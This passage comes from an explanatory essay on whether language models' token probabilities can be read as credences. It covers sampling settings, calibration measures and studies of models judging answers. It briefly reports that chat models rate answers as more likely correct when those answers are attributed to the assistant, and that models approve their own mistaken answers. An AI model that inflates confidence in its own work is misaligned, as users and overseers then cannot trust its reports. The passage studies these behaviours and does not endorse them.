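This determines which answer is most probable, but not its exact probability. The total probability of the strings that mean "whirlpool bath" could be anything from 0.55 to 0.65. In the Canberra table, someone who knew only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" could be sure that "Yes" is the more probable answer, because the gap between them, 0.45, is larger than the leftover probability, 0.35. But the total for affirmative answers could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.90.

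Wiegreffe and colleagues shrank the leftover probability by listing the options in the prompt and showing the model an example or two. With two examples and a model trained to follow instructions, competition could have affected at most 5% of the answers on each of their three tests. However, listing the options sometimes made base models less accurate. It also changes the prompt, so we can't assume that the new prompt measures the same thing with less noise.

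### Counting sampled answers

When there is no list of options, the natural extension of the additive principle is to sum over every string with the right meaning. Wagner and Abend write this as

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{w\,:\,\phi(w)=y}p(w\mid x)$$

where $\phi$ is a rule that assigns each string *w* to the answer it expresses. Nobody can list all these strings, because there are infinitely many ways to say yes. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023 to sample a number of answers from the model, group those that mean the same, and use the size of each group as an estimate. (Whether probabilities grouped in this way match the rate of correct answers is the question of semantic calibration.) The estimate is noisy. If the true total is 0.70, a hundred samples will usually give a share between about 0.61 and 0.79. Hedges cause trouble here as well. Wagner and Abend ask which group "probably heads"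 should join, and a long answer may contain a dozen claims, each of which belongs in a group of its own.

Sampling also makes the measurement depend on the temperature the user sets. Keeling and Street object that a credence should depend only on what is in the model. Temperature *T* raises the odds between two answers to the power 1/*T*. At a temperature of 0.5, odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1, so a split of 0.80 to 0.20 becomes 0.94 to 0.06.

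Lowering the temperature can reverse a model's answer when one meaning is split between several wordings. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model gives 0.30 to "Yes", 0.30 to "Sure" and 0.40 to "No". The affirmative answer has a total probability of 0.60. That total falls to 0.53 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.39 at 0.25, because lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely single string, which is "No".

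Many services also sample only from the most likely tokens. With top-*p* sampling, the software draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value *p*. If *p* is 0.75, a model that assigns 0.80 to one answer and 0.20 to the other will give the first answer every time and look completely certain. Top-*k* sampling, which keeps only the *k* most likely tokens, has the same effect when *k* is 1.

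Keeling and Street propose keeping the temperature at its training value, normally 1, and setting top-*p* to 1 so that no token is excluded. Training adjusted the model's parameters to improve the probabilities at that temperature, so changing the temperature afterwards undoes whatever match the probabilities had with how texts continue.

Even with these settings, which remove two known distortions, they find no positive reason to believe that the share of sampled answers tracks a credence. The share could be a good or a poor measure of it.

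Keeling and Street object to stated probabilities on similar grounds. Sampling involves chance, so a model that writes "95%" might have written "80%" on another run, and a single report can't be read directly as the model's credence. This objection seems easier to meet than the others, because we can ask the model a hundred times. They accept that if nearly all the replies fall between 93% and 97%, it is plausible to infer a credence of around 95%. People's reports of their own confidence vary a little too. As with sampled answers, we still lack an account of how a credence inside the model would determine the replies.

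### Fitting the bridge to a known probability

A bridge principle can also be fitted to cases where the right probability is known, rather than chosen in advance. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* does this for questions with a fixed set of possible answers. In its medical illustration, a model gives "urgent review" 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. These mean the same for the patient, so the urgent state gets 0.60. The method puts phrases that fit none of the states into a separate category and rescales the states' probabilities to add up to 1. These steps apply the normalised principle. A formula fitted on separate cases then converts the result into an estimate of the probability the evidence supports, which might change the 0.60 to 0.51.

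The main experiment used simulated cases in which the evidence fixed an exact probability for each of three states. For each of two small GPT models, the formula was fitted on 240 cases and tested on 100 new ones. The average error was about 0.04 on a distance measure that is zero for identical distributions. After grouping and rescaling alone, how evenly a model spread its probability over the answers had almost no correlation with how uncertain the case really was (−0.001). After the last step, the correlation was 0.74.

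The results also bear on the objection about paraphrases. Rewording the prompt left the estimates within a preset margin in 94% of cases for one model and 100% for the other, but moving the evidence ahead of the definitions of the states lowered these figures to 71% and 81%. The work also gives a reason to track the probability outside the listed answers, because rescaling magnifies errors. Small mistakes in grouping and scoring could shift the final probabilities by a total of 0.075 when the listed answers cover 80% of the probability, and the same mistakes could shift them by 0.30 when the answers cover only 20%.

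A fitted bridge estimates the probability the evidence supports, which may be far from anything the model believes. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026), a companion paper, gives an example where the model's raw probabilities almost exclusively favour one state while the reference calculation favours another. If a model made this mistake consistently, a fitted bridge could reverse it. The corrected number would be useful to a doctor, but it would be strange to call it the model's own credence. The calibration paper makes no such claim, and its tests cover a few fixed answers, not free text.

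### A procedure

For someone who has access to a model's probabilities and wants one number for a proposition, these steps avoid the known errors:

1. Put the proposition as a yes-or-no question. Before looking at any results, decide which complete answers count as assent, dissent and hedging.
2. Use a temperature of 1 and no top-*p* or top-*k* cut-off. Many services report only the likeliest tokens, and a token missing from their list has an unknown probability, not a probability of zero.
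3. Divide the total for assent by the total for assent and dissent. Report the probability of hedged answers and of everything else next to it. For the table, that means 0.82, with 0.08 hedged and 0.07 elsewhere. If the last two are large, change the question instead of trusting the ratio.
4. Repeat with several paraphrases, with the parts of the prompt in a different order, and with the proposition negated. Report the range.
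5. Before using the number as a chance of being right, compare it with known answers to questions of the same kind.

Suppose all of this works perfectly, and every wording gives 0.82. The model may assign a probability of 82% to Canberra being the capital. Or it may assign that a probability of 100% and estimate that 18% of the people who give a straight answer will get it wrong. A bridge principle adds up the probabilities of every way of saying yes, and the total is the same in both cases, so it can't show which reading is right.

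## Testing whether base models are calibrated, and what calibration shows

We can't check a single probability of 0.82 for Canberra, because Canberra either is the capital of Australia or isn't. But we can take a thousand answers that each get about 0.82 and check whether about 82% of them are correct. Base models often do well on this test. That looks like good evidence for the credence reading, since a careful, well-informed person's degrees of belief would pass too, but how good it is depends on what else could pass.

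### Measuring calibration

The test needs a set of questions with an answer key, meaning a list of the answers that count as correct. For each question we record the model's most probable answer, the probability of that answer (the model's "confidence") and whether the answer matches the key. We then sort the questions into bins by confidence, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. Here are invented results for 1,000 questions:

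| Confidence | Questions | Average confidence | Correct answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 200 | 0.55 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 300 | 0.75 | 240 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.95 | 425 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

A reliability diagram plots each bin as a point, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. In this example, the first and last points fall below the diagonal because the model is overconfident in those bins, and the middle point lies above it because the model is underconfident there.

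The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of questions in each bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here *N* is the number of questions, *M* the number of bins and $B_m$ the set of questions in bin *m*. The example gives 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.075. Over the whole test, the model's average confidence (0.81) exceeds its accuracy (0.765) by only 0.045, because the underconfidence in the middle bin offsets some of the overconfidence elsewhere. The absolute values in the formula prevent this cancellation between bins, but errors within a bin can still cancel.

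Researchers calculate the ECE in different ways, so figures from different papers are often not comparable. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses ten bins of equal width. Whether the calculation includes only the top answer or every option often matters more. Suppose a model gives 0.90 to its top answer on every four-option question, splits the rest evenly, and is right 80% of the time. The ECE is 0.10 for the top answers alone but 0.05 for all four options, because the gap for each unlikely option is only about 0.03.

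### Lettered options and true/false questions

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues ran a large set of calibration tests on base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a question, a list of options labelled (A), (B), (C) and so on, and the word "Answer:". The researchers compared the probabilities of the letters. Because each answer is a single token, this format avoids splitting probability between different wordings of the same answer. The models were less well calibrated when they had to write out the chosen option in full.

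The questions came from BIG Bench (a large collection of tests by many researchers), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and several other sets. The largest models' calibration curves were close to the diagonal, even on a logic test that was difficult for them. In almost all cases calibration improved with model size, and it also improved when the prompt included five example questions with answers. Calibration was not noticeably better on the BIG Bench tasks with higher accuracy.

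Either interpretation could explain the effect of the examples. Showing a model what kind of answer to give could help it express what it has learned. But a run of correct answers is also evidence that the writer knows the subject, which would move the token probability towards the model's credence. The experiment did not separate these effects.

Kadavath and colleagues then replaced the last option in each MMLU question with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply, and the probability on that option was badly calibrated. Even the largest model chose it too rarely, and putting 20 examples in the prompt didn't help. With ordinary options, a model only has to compare their plausibility, but "none of the above" also requires it to judge whether any of them is right. Good calibration in the usual format may therefore overstate how well a model can assess a single claim. If exam authors seldom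 make "none of the above" the correct answer, a good predictor of exam texts should seldom choose it, which could also partly explain the result.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested claims one at a time. They took the correct answer to each multiple-choice question and one random wrong answer, and asked models whether each was true or false. On BIG Bench, the largest model was again well calibrated, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. If a model does better than chance in this format, and especially if it is calibrated, the researchers take the probability on "True" to indicate whether the model believes the answer.

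More recent base models are also fairly well calibrated on lettered questions. For six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found an ECE of between 0.04 and 0.10 on MMLU, counting all four options. The larger Gemma model had a higher ECE than the smaller one (0.10 against 0.06), even though it answered more questions correctly (73% against 49%). Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, measured the probabilities of answer letters in base and post-trained models, and found much higher calibration error on multi-step problems than on questions of fact.

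### Free answers, grouped by meaning

Most questions don't come with a list of options. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether base models are calibrated on such open-ended questions. They sampled 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 1, grouped the responses that gave the same answer, and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 responses name Canberra, however they word it, the confidence is 0.70. The model is counted as correct if the largest group matches the answer key. A model is semantically calibrated if its confidence, measured this way, matches its accuracy.

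The study used four datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models), GSM8K (school maths problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mainly competition maths). The models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Each prompt included five examples that showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or (for maths only) with written reasoning before the answer. For the trivia and factual questions, another language model judged which answers were equivalent, so that "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" would count as the same answer. There were over 650 evaluations, counting both base and post-trained versions.

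Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated on all four datasets. Answering in full sentences, which allow many more wordings, instead of a few words made little difference. Even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated, and the more accurate models were no better calibrated than the others. This differs from the 2022 finding that calibration improves with size, but that finding concerned the probabilities of single letters.

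With only 50 samples per question, the confidences are noisy. This blurs the reliability diagrams somewhat, but most of them use thousands of questions, so random errors can't easily produce a curve that follows the diagonal.

Base models that reasoned before answering maths questions were poorly calibrated and, unexpectedly, underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that on GSM8K the most common answer was almost always right but often led by a modest margin. For example, if 30 of 50 solutions reach the correct number and the other 20 are spread over various wrong ones, the confidence is 0.60, even though the most common answer on questions like this is correct nearly every time.

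The 0.60 is instead a good estimate of the chance that any one of the model's solutions is correct. The majority answer can be much more reliable than a typical single answer, as with the 101 people answering independently.

Müller and colleagues got a better result after long reasoning. The share of responses that agreed on an answer was well calibrated, even for difficult science problems. However, they tested only instruction-tuned and reasoning models, because base models couldn't manage the long answers. They also had models judge each multiple-choice option separately, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues scored only the most common answer. The two results are therefore compatible, and Müller and colleagues' result doesn't explain why base models are underconfident.

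Calibration also depends on how we turn token probabilities into a confidence. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used base models to score answers written by the post-trained versions, taking the average probability of an answer's tokens as the confidence. This takes less compute than sampling. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ECE was 0.03 on TriviaQA but 0.30 on SQuAD, another set of factual questions. One possible reason for large errors is that the average over tokens isn't the probability of the answer. A three-token name might have token probabilities of 0.40, 1 and 1, because the first token determines the other two. The average is then 0.80, but the probability of the whole name is 0.40.

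### Why training on text produces calibration

The log loss used in pretraining scores individual tokens, not groups of answers with the same meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues nevertheless argue that minimising it produces semantic calibration as a by-product. They reason that a simple adjustment could lower a miscalibrated model's loss, and that training should already have made any adjustment that simple.

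Take all the questions on which a model has a confidence of 0.70, and suppose that the reference text gives the model's top answer on only 60% of them. The model could do better by giving less probability to every wording of its top answer on these questions. To make the adjustment precise, let *c* be the confidence and *a* the share of reference texts that agree with the top answer. Multiply the probability of every string in the top group by $e^\tau$ (a negative τ makes the group less likely), then rescale so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The average loss on these questions changes by

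$$\Delta(\tau)=\ln\!\left(1-c+c\,e^{\tau}\right)-a\tau$$

The logarithm comes from the rescaling, which affects every string. The last term comes from the reference texts that fall in the top group. The slope of this function at τ = 0 is $c-a$. In the example it is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, so making τ slightly negative lowers the loss. The best value is τ ≈ −0.44, which lowers the confidence to exactly 0.60 and reduces the loss by about 0.023 per question.

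If *c* equals *a*, the slope is zero. Because the function curves upwards everywhere, a zero slope means that neither raising nor lowering the confidence can reduce the loss. So a model is calibrated at every level of confidence exactly when no adjustment of this kind can reduce its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this equivalence for any way of grouping answers.

Their proof develops an idea from *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023), which studies predictors in general. The paper proves that a predictor is calibrated if simple corrections to its output would not reduce the loss by much. The predictor therefore doesn't have to be ideal, which no real training run achieves. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar argument for a weaker property. It considers rescaling all response probabilities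 above a single threshold. If no such rescaling would lower the loss, the model gives those responses the right total probability, though it could still be miscalibrated at particular levels of confidence.

The next step is an assumption that training removes every easy adjustment. Nakkiran and colleagues find this plausible because it doesn't require a nearly perfect model. It would also explain why image classifiers are often overconfident while base language models aren't. Developers of image classifiers often keep training to improve accuracy after the loss on new images starts rising, whereas developers of language models watch the loss on new text and stop before it rises.

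Whether an adjustment is easy depends on what the model can predict about its own answer. The adjustment applies to complete answers, but the model produces one token at a time, so it has to start adjusting at the first token. Suppose it needs to lower the total probability of Canberra answers from 0.70 to 0.60. It should multiply the probability of each possible next token by $1-g+g\,e^{\tau}$, where *g* is the chance that the response will end up naming Canberra if that token comes next. This factor is $e^{\tau}$, or about 0.64, for "Canberra", where *g* is 1, and 1 for "Sydney", where *g* is 0. For "It's", which could lead to either answer, *g* might be 0.70, making the factor 0.75. The model then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1 and repeats the procedure for the following token.

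To do this, the network must be able to compute *g* before it has written the answer. It needs to compute how likely it is to give each answer, not which answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if these probabilities are available inside the network, a small extra circuit is enough to make the adjustment. They don't prove that training will produce that circuit.

A model that answers a trivia question directly should be able to predict its own answers fairly easily. With a difficult maths problem, it may be unable to do so until it has written out the reasoning, since otherwise there would be little point in reasoning. The theory therefore predicts calibration for direct answers but doesn't guarantee it when a base model reasons first, which fits the results. It also doesn't guarantee calibration for models trained on rewards, because the argument relies on the log loss.

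To test the theory more directly, the researchers trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, how often the model would give each answer. They compared the add-ons' errors with the models' calibration errors for all three styles of response. Calibration was good where the answers were easy to predict. Both errors were large for all five models when they wrote out their reasoning, and for the smallest model when it answered in full sentences. The correlation therefore comes mostly from the difference between reasoning and answering directly, which could have other causes. The smallest model's failure with full sentences is more specific support for the theory, but it is a single case.

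Base models are still miscalibrated over long stretches of text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares models' average log loss on human text with their average log loss on text they generate themselves. The two should be equal for a calibrated model. Kang and colleagues found them roughly equal for replies in conversations, but Cao and colleagues found that over passages of up to 1,024 tokens, models' log loss on their own text rose steadily. Errors build up because a model is trained only on continuing real text, but when it generates, any odd token it produces becomes part of the text it has to continue.

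This drift was only slightly smaller in bigger models for encyclopedia articles and stories. According to the fitted trend, a model ten times the size would have about 11% less error on these texts, and half the error on computer code. So a base model's probabilities may be well calibrated for a one-word answer but not near the end of a long generated essay.

### Agreement with the text and agreement with the facts

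In the proof, an answer counts as correct if the reference text gives it, whether or not it is true. The theory therefore predicts that a base model's confidence in its top answer will match how often texts of the relevant kind give that answer. The confidence will match how often the answer is true only if the texts are also true.

Base models are mostly calibrated on trivia and school maths. The answer keys are reliable, and people who write up such questions usually get them right. A model with sensible credences would be calibrated on these tests, and so would a model that predicts what informed, sincere writers would say, so the good results fit both readings equally well.

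Strictly, the theory applies only if the test resembles the model's training text. No base model trained only on school maths problems, but Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that pretraining text is varied enough for models to behave as if they had trained on each test. They make an exception for TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, because their theory gives no reason to expect calibration there. This exception fits the view that token probabilities predict what a writer would say, although a defender of the credence reading could reply that widespread misconceptions mislead believers too.

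To be calibrated on several kinds of text at once, a model must be able to tell them apart. Suppose a model knows every capital, and half its questions come from an atlas that is right 99% of the time and half from a forum that is right 55% of the time. If the model can't tell which source it is continuing, its best probability for the correct answer is 0.77, which is calibrated for the mixture but too low for the atlas and too high for the forum. To do better, it has to infer the source from clues in the text, as the writer reading describes. The datasets in the study were easy to tell apart, so the models could have passed by adapting to each one.

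### Two counterexamples

A model can have an ECE of zero on a true/false test without being able to read the statements. If exactly half the statements are true and the model always gives "True" a probability of 0.50, all its predictions fall in one bin, and half the statements in that bin are true. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about their weaker form of calibration, which a model can satisfy with no knowledge of a language by giving every string the same probability.

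Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested two chat models on medical exam questions, then corrected their overconfidence by fitting a temperature to some of the answers. Afterwards, the model Jais had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.04 in both languages. But its accuracy was just 37% in English and 31% in Arabic, and most of its confidences were close to the roughly 25% accuracy expected from guessing. It had become calibrated largely because it now gave nearly all its answers the same low confidence.

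The other model, Qwen2.5, had a higher (worse) ECE in English (0.07), but its confidence was much more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Mariya measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.50. In English, Jais scored 0.60 and Qwen scored 0.73. When Qwen answered only the 20% of English questions on which it was most confident, its error rate fell from 44% to 10%.

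In the second counterexample, the model has complete knowledge but appears miscalibrated. Suppose the training texts are full of true/false quizzes, in which 30% of writers answer each question falsely and nothing in the text identifies those writers. A model that has every fact right and predicts the mix of answers perfectly gives each correct answer a probability of 0.70. If we score it against what the next writer says, its ECE is zero. If we score it against an answer key, its ECE is 0.30, because its top answer is always right but its confidence is always 0.70.

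Researchers who train classifiers on human judgements have met the same problem. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) considers a classifier that exactly predicts how people's judgements divide on each item. Its accuracy is perfect when scored against the majority's judgement, but it counts as badly calibrated because its confidence is below 1 wherever people disagree. It could improve its calibration score only by misrepresenting how people judge. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) still uses the ECE but scores each prediction against the judgement of one randomly chosen person. The perfect predictor of quiz writers would also be perfectly calibrated on that measure.

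Scoring a model against an answer key can also fail to show whether its probabilities are credences or predictions of what a writer would say. Suppose 70% of writers agree on an answer to every question, and that this majority is right on 70% of the questions and shares a misconception on the rest. A model that only predicts writers always gives the majority's answer 0.70, and that answer is correct 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated against both the text and the facts, even though its 0.70 measures only agreement among writers. We would notice this only by looking at the misconceptions separately.

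### What informative confidence requires

The first counterexample depends on the model giving the same probability to every statement. Compare it with a model that gives "True" a probability of 0.90 for half the statements and 0.10 for the other half, and is calibrated in both groups. Both models have an ECE of zero. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false), tells them apart. If we group statements by the probability *c* that they receive, and write *a* for the share of each group that is true and *w* for the group's share of the test, then

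$$\text{Brier}=\sum w\,(c-a)^2+\sum w\,a(1-a)$$

The first sum measures miscalibration and is zero for both models. The second sum is small when the statements in each group are nearly all true or nearly all false. It is 0.25 for the model that always gives 0.50 and 0.09 for the other model. Information about the test as a whole, such as the fact that half the statements are true, is not enough to reach 0.09. The other model's probabilities have to vary with the truth of individual statements, and on average each one carries about 0.53 bits of information about whether its statement is true, while the constant 0.50 carries none.

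Calibration results can show that a model has information about the world, or at least about how its own answers relate to the world. If a model is calibrated on both TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and gets fewer answers right on SimpleQA, it must be less confident there on average. If it is calibrated across a wide range of confidences within one test, it must be separating the questions it tends to get right from the ones it tends to get wrong. Both require such information. Kadavath and colleagues' requirement that a model do better than chance at true/false questions rules out a model that always gives 0.50, which needs no such information. It doesn't rule out the model that predicts what unreliable quiz writers would say, which has plenty of information about the world but still gives probabilities that aren't credences.

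As with the composer's year of birth, some of a calibrated model's uncertainty is about the world, not the writer. Kalai and colleagues consider training texts that contain no errors. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in those texts appear only once, a calibrated base model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The writers knew the dates, so these errors come from what the model hasn't learned.

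The base models that answered GSM8K problems directly are a similar case with real data. All the examples in the prompt gave correct answers, so a good predictor should predict that the writer will be right again. The models still spread probability over several numbers because they had to answer without working through the problem, and the spread was well calibrated. In such cases the two readings agree, and we can reasonably use the probability as a credence in the answer.

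## Asking a model to judge its own answers

The probability a model gives to "Canberra" depends partly on who it expects to be answering. We might get closer to what the model has learned by showing it a finished answer and asking whether the answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues tested this in 2022 and called the resulting number P(True). It takes two prompts:

1. Give the model a question and sample an answer at a temperature of 1.
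2. Show the model the question again with that answer, labelled as a proposed answer, and ask whether it is (A) true or (B) false. The probability of "(A)" is P(True).

A common variant applies the normalised principle, dividing a verdict's probability by the total probability of the two verdicts. The verdict is one token however long the answer is, so the method works even when the answer is a whole computer program.

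P(True) remains a popular baseline, but many newer models don't begin their response with "True" or "False". *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) points out that some start with formatting marks, and that reasoning models start with a special thinking token. It therefore searches the response for "True" or "False" and uses the probability at that position. If the model has already reached a verdict in its reasoning by then, this probability may show little more than that the "True" or "False" agrees with that reasoning.

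### What the 2022 experiments found

Kadavath and colleagues used five main tasks: TriviaQA, GSM8K with written reasoning, arithmetic, supplying the last word of a passage (Lambada) and writing short Python programs (HumanEval). When their largest base model, with 52 billion parameters, gave its own answer a P(True) above 0.5, that answer was far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. This difference grew with model size, which the researchers took as a sign that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them as they get larger.

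With a fixed prompt of six hand-written examples, the model's P(True) clearly separated correct answers from wrong ones, but it was badly calibrated and often close to 0.5. With 20 examples from the same test, it became reasonably well calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved the AUROC (the chance that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one).

Showing the model several of its own answers also helped. For a question about the third president of the United States, the prompt might list Jefferson twice and Monroe, Adams and Washington once each, then ask whether "James Monroe" is correct. Results improved significantly on tasks with short answers and less on programs and worked maths. A likely reason is that the list shows how far the model's answers agree, which is harder to see between long programs. Nakkiran and colleagues used the same kind of agreement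 to measure confidence.

### Predicting an evaluator

"True" is a token like any other, so on the writer reading, P(True) estimates how likely the writer is to put "True" next. The writer is now someone evaluating an answer instead of someone answering the question. Kadavath and colleagues say the model judges whether an answer is correct "according to accepted truth in the wider world (i.e. according to humans)", which is compatible with this reading.

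The earlier formula for writers, $hk+m(1-k)$, therefore also gives P(True). Here *k* is the model's credence that the proposed answer is correct, *h* is the probability that the evaluator writes "True" if the answer is correct, and *m* is the probability that the evaluator writes "True" if it is incorrect.

Suppose *k* is 0.80. An evaluator who marks from an answer key has *h* = 1 and *m* = 0, so P(True) is 0.80. If the evaluator also accepts half of all wrong answers, P(True) is 0.90. If the evaluator marks at random, it is 0.50. An evaluator who has no key, knows only what the model knows and has to pick the likelier verdict will always pick "True", so P(True) is 1, as with the guess about the unseen coin.

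So P(True) can still be read as a prediction of what a writer would say. But it has an advantage over the probability of the answer, because people who mark answers, such as teachers and quiz-setters, usually know which ones are right. In case A, the model was certain that the answer was Canberra but gave it a probability of only 0.80 because the person answering might be careless. Its P(True) for "Canberra" could still be close to 1.

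As with the lettered questions, examples in the prompt help determine whom the model predicts. Twenty correct verdicts suggest an evaluator with an answer key, which moves *h* towards 1 and *m* towards 0. Random examples from the test also show roughly how often the proposed answers are right. The fixed prompt marked three of its six answers true, which may be one reason so many probabilities stayed near 0.5. Alternatively, the examples might only help the model express a credence it already has.

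Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested how worked examples change a model's answers. They gave a small post-trained Qwen model 1,200 logic problems and asked whether a proposed conclusion followed from the premises. The conclusions came from a prepared set, not from the model itself, and half were valid. Without examples, the model answered "YES" every time, but the gap between its raw scores for "YES" and "NO" separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.89. Four worked examples raised accuracy from 50% to 82%, while the ranking of the conclusions stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.79). Subtracting one fixed number from every gap, with no examples, raised accuracy to 81%.

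The examples therefore mostly corrected a general tendency to say yes and added little information about particular conclusions. The formula gives the same pattern if the model first predicts an evaluator who accepts almost anything, say with *h* = 0.99 and *m* = 0.95. Every probability then lies between 0.95 and 0.99, but conclusions with a higher *k* still get higher probabilities. Examples of a stricter evaluator would spread the probabilities out without changing *k*. A simple bias towards the word "YES" would produce the same pattern, so the experiment doesn't show that the model represents an evaluator.

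The choice of labels can distort the results even more. When Villuri and colleagues replaced the word labels with the letters A and B, a larger Qwen model's ranking was almost perfectly reversed for one order of the options, with an AUROC of 0.03. This matters for P(True), which is often measured as the probability of a lettered option.

An evaluator with an answer key can also mark answers wrongly if the key is flawed. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 TriviaQA questions, then checked by hand every answer that the automatic marking had rejected. Four of DeepSeek's rejected answers and three of Sonnet's were correct. The paper also dropped a question about the origin of French fries because its answer is disputed. These changes raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 0.86 to 0.91 and Sonnet's from 0.88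 to 0.92. If DeepSeek had given each answer a P(True) of 0.91, it would have looked overconfident under the automatic marking and calibrated after the corrections.

### Whose answer is it?

Researchers often call this self-evaluation, but a base model has no record of which words it wrote. Its answer becomes part of the text, and the network performs the same computation whether the words came from the model or from someone else. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. A base model could identify its own writing only from clues such as style.

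Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, tested whether a model can recognize its own writing. They showed Llama 3 8B one text at a time and asked whether it had written the text. The base model gave "Yes" a higher probability for its own text than for a human's in 48.5% to 50.3% of cases, depending on the kind of text, which is no better than chance. The chat version did so in 52% to 66% of cases, and the researchers think it had learned its own style during post-training. The chat model assigned higher probability to its own texts than to the human ones, which could have helped it tell them apart, but its answers hardly correlated with this probability. A model's judgment of a text evidently doesn't have to draw on the probabilities it assigns to the words in that text.

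A model can struggle to spot its own mistakes even when it doesn't recognise them as its own. Kadavath and colleagues found that answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge. If a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will answer "Sydney" and then approve that answer, because both steps rely on the same error.

Chat models do get information about authorship, because the prompt marks each message as the user's or the assistant's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answers to MMLU questions in either a user message or an assistant message and asked six post-trained models whether the answer was correct. P(True) was on average 15.8 percentage points higher when the answer was in an assistant message. For GPT-5.2, the gap was 7.6 points. The researchers inserted all four options for each question in turn, so many of the answers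 attributed to the assistant were ones the model would not have chosen. The effect therefore comes from the attribution and doesn't require the model to have produced the answer.

This result favours the writer reading. Someone who has just given an answer will usually stand by it when asked, so a model that predicts the assistant's next words should predict "True" more often when the answer is attributed to the assistant. A defender of the credence reading can reply that the source of an answer is evidence about whether it is correct, since a good assistant is right more often than a typical user. This reply could also explain why the confidences in the four options added up to far more than 100%, since each prompt presents a different option as the assistant's choice. But attributing answers to the assistant also made calibration worse on open-ended questions and maths problems, so if the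 models treat authorship as evidence, they give it too much weight.

### Failures on harder material

*The Riddle of Reflection* (2025) is a harsher test of self-evaluation, in which models answered Indian riddles and then said "Yes" or "No" to whether each answer was right. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, 39%. It accepted all of its correct answers but rejected only 4.34% of its wrong ones. It therefore said "Yes" to about 97% of its answers, and the answers it accepted were right 40% of the time, compared with 39% for all its answers. This doesn't settle how much information Gemini had, because a model can say "Yes" every time while its probabilities still separate right answers from wrong ones, as the small Qwen model in the logic test shows.

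On questions about data in tables, P(True) is poor even at ranking right answers above wrong ones. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found that its AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.61 for three models, little better than guessing. Gemini scored 0.51 with P(True) but 0.81 when it wrote out a probability instead. If P(True) and the written probability expressed the same credence, they should rank the answers similarly. The difference is less surprising if both are predictions of what a writer would say, since the model is predicting a different statement under each prompt.

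Models can also hold information about correctness that P(True) leaves out. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) sampled 1,000 answers from each of three models to each of about 1,700 factual questions, and compared how well various scores ranked correct answers above wrong ones for the same question. A simple classifier that used the models' internal states did better than both P(True) and the probability of the answer. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. A general tendency to say "True" can't explain this, because it would raise P(True) for every answer to a question alike and leave their order unchanged. However, the classifier had the advantage of being trained on answers marked as correct or incorrect.

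### Training a model to predict whether it knows

Kadavath and colleagues had earlier applied the same kind of training to questions shown without a proposed answer. They call the resulting probability P(IK), for "I know". For each training question, they sampled 30 answers at a temperature of 1 and marked them against the answer key. They added a new output to the network, called a classifier head, and trained the whole network to predict the marks from the question alone. If 20 of the 30 answers were correct, the question appeared in the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know".

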